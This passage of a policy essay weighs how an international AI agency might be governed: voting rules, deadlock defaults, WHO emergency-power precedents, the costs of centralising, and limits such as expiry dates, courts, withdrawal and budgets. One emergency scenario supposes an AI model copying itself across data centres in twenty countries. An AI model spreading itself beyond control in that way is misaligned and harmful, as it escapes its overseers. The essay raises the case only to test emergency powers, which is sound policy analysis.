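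Most parliaments would probably not take part. In 2024 about a fifth of European chambers sent at least one objection. If parliaments holding a fifth of the world's votes all objected to the same proposal, they would have about 77 votes, far short of the number needed. Many countries also have fewer staff who could assess a technical proposal in eight weeks. In a one-party state, the parliament would only repeat the government's view.

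On the other hand, the 65 least populous states, with only about 1 per cent of the world's people, could force a review by themselves. This power would do little harm if a review meant only a delay and a written answer, but it would be much harder to defend if the objectors could stop an urgent safety rule.

### Who could block a decision, and who would leave

Members' votes on the rules matter more than a right to object. Each state can have one vote, or votes can be weighted by states' population or importance to AI. A double majority requires a majority on two of these measures.

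| Voting rule | Who could block | Who would have most reason to leave |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds needed | Any 65 states | The United States and China, with two of 193 votes |
| Votes by population, two-thirds needed | India and China together, with about 35 per cent | The United States, with about 4 per cent |
| Votes by AI investment, simple majority | Probably the United States alone | Almost everybody else |
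| Double majority of all states and of states with frontier developers | 97 states, or half of the states with developers | Any state that thinks deadlock is dangerous |

Weighting votes by investment would give the United States control. It accounts for 84 per cent of the $906 billion that Kerry and colleagues attribute to the United States, China, France and Germany. Other states would need to add more than $600 billion to outvote it together. A treaty could cap each state's share, but a large state can block decisions with far fewer votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent.

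A double majority seems the fairest of the four, since neither group could impose rules on the other. If six states had frontier developers, four of them would have to agree, so the United States and China would need a third state to block a decision. Both countries might refuse to join unless each had a veto, and granting those vetoes would bring the agency close to the two-power council that Scher and colleagues propose.

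The more consent a rule needs, the more important it is to settle what happens when members fail to agree. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If the computation threshold stays fixed during a two-year deadlock, developers can lawfully reach an ability that once took nine times as much computation. States that want looser rules then need only block a decision. If the threshold falls automatically unless members vote to keep it, deadlock favours the cautious states instead. Governments would have to choose one of these defaults in the treaty, and would probably argue about it as much as about the voting rules.

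### Emergency powers and the World Health Organization

The most recent dispute over a world body's emergency powers concerns the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. He can then issue temporary recommendations, for example on travel. Governments have no duty to obey these recommendations, which expire after three months unless he renews them.

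In June 2024, governments agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, creating a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and promising more help for poorer countries. During the negotiations, some governments had proposed removing the words that described WHO recommendations as non-binding. Negotiators dropped that proposal, but it gave critics a good reason to read the drafts closely.

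The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, when it was already leaving the WHO, saying that they threatened national sovereignty and were vague and broad. The WHO answered that the final text respected sovereignty and that the WHO had no power to order lockdowns or other national measures. It was right about the text, but critics could still argue that a declaration puts pressure on governments even when it doesn't legally bind them, because a minister who ignores official advice is blamed if people die.

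They also worried about how the amendments took effect. Every state that did not reject the amendments within a fixed period was bound by them. This procedure brought the amendments into force 15 months after governments adopted them, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took more than seven years. But it could also bind a government that was not paying attention to rules its parliament had never discussed.

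The WHO's experience gives reason to fear both too much discretion and too little power. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency over mpox although his expert committee was divided and most of its members opposed it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice. The WHO renewed the COVID-19 emergency every three months for more than three years. The renewals were not necessarily an abuse, since the virus was still spreading, but the expiry dates did not by themselves keep the emergency short.

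A similar non-binding power would probably be too weak for some AI emergencies. If a model were copying itself between data centres in twenty countries, recommendations would help only where governments were willing to act. An agency with binding powers could order those data centres to disconnect, but an order based on a false alarm could shut down hospitals that used the same computers. The treaty could limit such orders to 72 hours and require the members to vote on any extension. Seventy-two hours is long enough to disconnect the machines but probably too short to find every copy of the model.

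Governments also use crisis powers for ordinary purposes. The European Parliament has objected to basing the EU's rearmament plan on Article 122, a crisis clause in the EU treaties, because the clause leaves the Parliament out. An AI agency would face the same temptation if its emergency procedure took two days instead of the usual two years. A list of specific triggers, such as confirmed theft of a dangerous model's weights, would make abuse harder but would leave the agency without emergency powers in a crisis nobody had foreseen.

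### What centralising gains and loses

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other world bodies to weigh these dangers against the benefits of a central organisation. One body can have more influence than many, and states save money by sending their few experts to a single forum. But central bodies are slow to create and hard to change, and they face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules.

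They found that two other considerations could favour either side. Scattered bodies may issue conflicting rules, but they may also learn to coordinate. States can also "forum shop", choosing whichever body suits them. Richer countries did this when they moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade body to forums they preferred, over the protests of developing countries. Activists can do it too, as when campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked forum and won a treaty elsewhere.

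Their account of the World Trade Organization describes a form of competence creep that no voting rule would prevent. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules, even though the WTO never had to order them to. A successful AI agency could have the same effect. If it set standards for testing frontier models, a health ministry might hesitate to demand more from a medical chatbot, although the agency had no authority over medicine.

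The paper's evidence on speed is even more worrying for AI regulation. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The later talks covered much more than tariffs, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties. But even a three-year negotiation would be slow compared with how quickly Ball expects costs to fall.

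Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body with a manageable set of tasks could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having many. A single agency gives lobbyists one target, and its public failure could discredit better proposals. They wrote before the first powerful chatbots, when waiting to see whether scattered efforts would coordinate themselves seemed to carry little risk. Waiting is riskier now, but a new body is no easier to design.

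### What each limit would cost

Cihon and colleagues mention regular renegotiation and expiry dates as ways to keep an institution adaptable. Governments could also limit an AI agency by listing its powers, submitting it to a court, keeping a right to leave and controlling its budget.

A list of powers is the most direct way to apply the rule of conferral, and it can work. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the WHO's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the organisation's work on health. But the same court had held in 1949 that the United Nations also has the powers it needs for its duties, even if its charter does not mention them. An AI treaty could rule out such implied powers, but the agency would then have to wait for an amendment whenever developers found a dangerous method that the list did not cover.

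Expiry dates put the burden of proof back on the higher body. Granat notes that the EU treaties have no rule for returning a power to member states once the reason for using it has gone. If an agency's authority over chips lapsed after five years, its supporters would have to show again that national action was insufficient. But states would know when the rules might end, and one could stockpile chips in the last year or demand concessions for its vote. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. When its members made it permanent in 1995, states without nuclear weapons gave up a regular chance to press the nuclear powers on disarmament.

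Judicial review would take time. In the French asylum case, 22 months passed between the challenge and the advocate general's opinion. If an agency's order stayed in force during the review, a company might lose its market before it won its case, but if the order were suspended, a dangerous model could spread in the meantime. Judges could decide urgent cases provisionally within days, but they would need access to secrets that governments and developers guard closely. States can also disable a court. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

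A right to withdraw is the strongest protection a state can have, but it is also the one that most endangers everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea used its exit to pursue a nuclear bomb. A longer notice period gives other states time to respond, but it makes governments more reluctant to join. The right also protects some states much more than others. An agency would change its plans to keep the United States or China, since it could achieve little without them, but it could carry on without a small state such as Togo.

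Budget control has the same bias. When the United States decided to leave the WHO, the organisation cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth. A large contributor to an AI agency could defund an inspection programme without winning a vote or going to court. Fixing contributions for five years at a time or placing a small levy on sales of advanced chips would protect the inspectors. But either would also remove one of the few ways governments can restrain an agency quickly.
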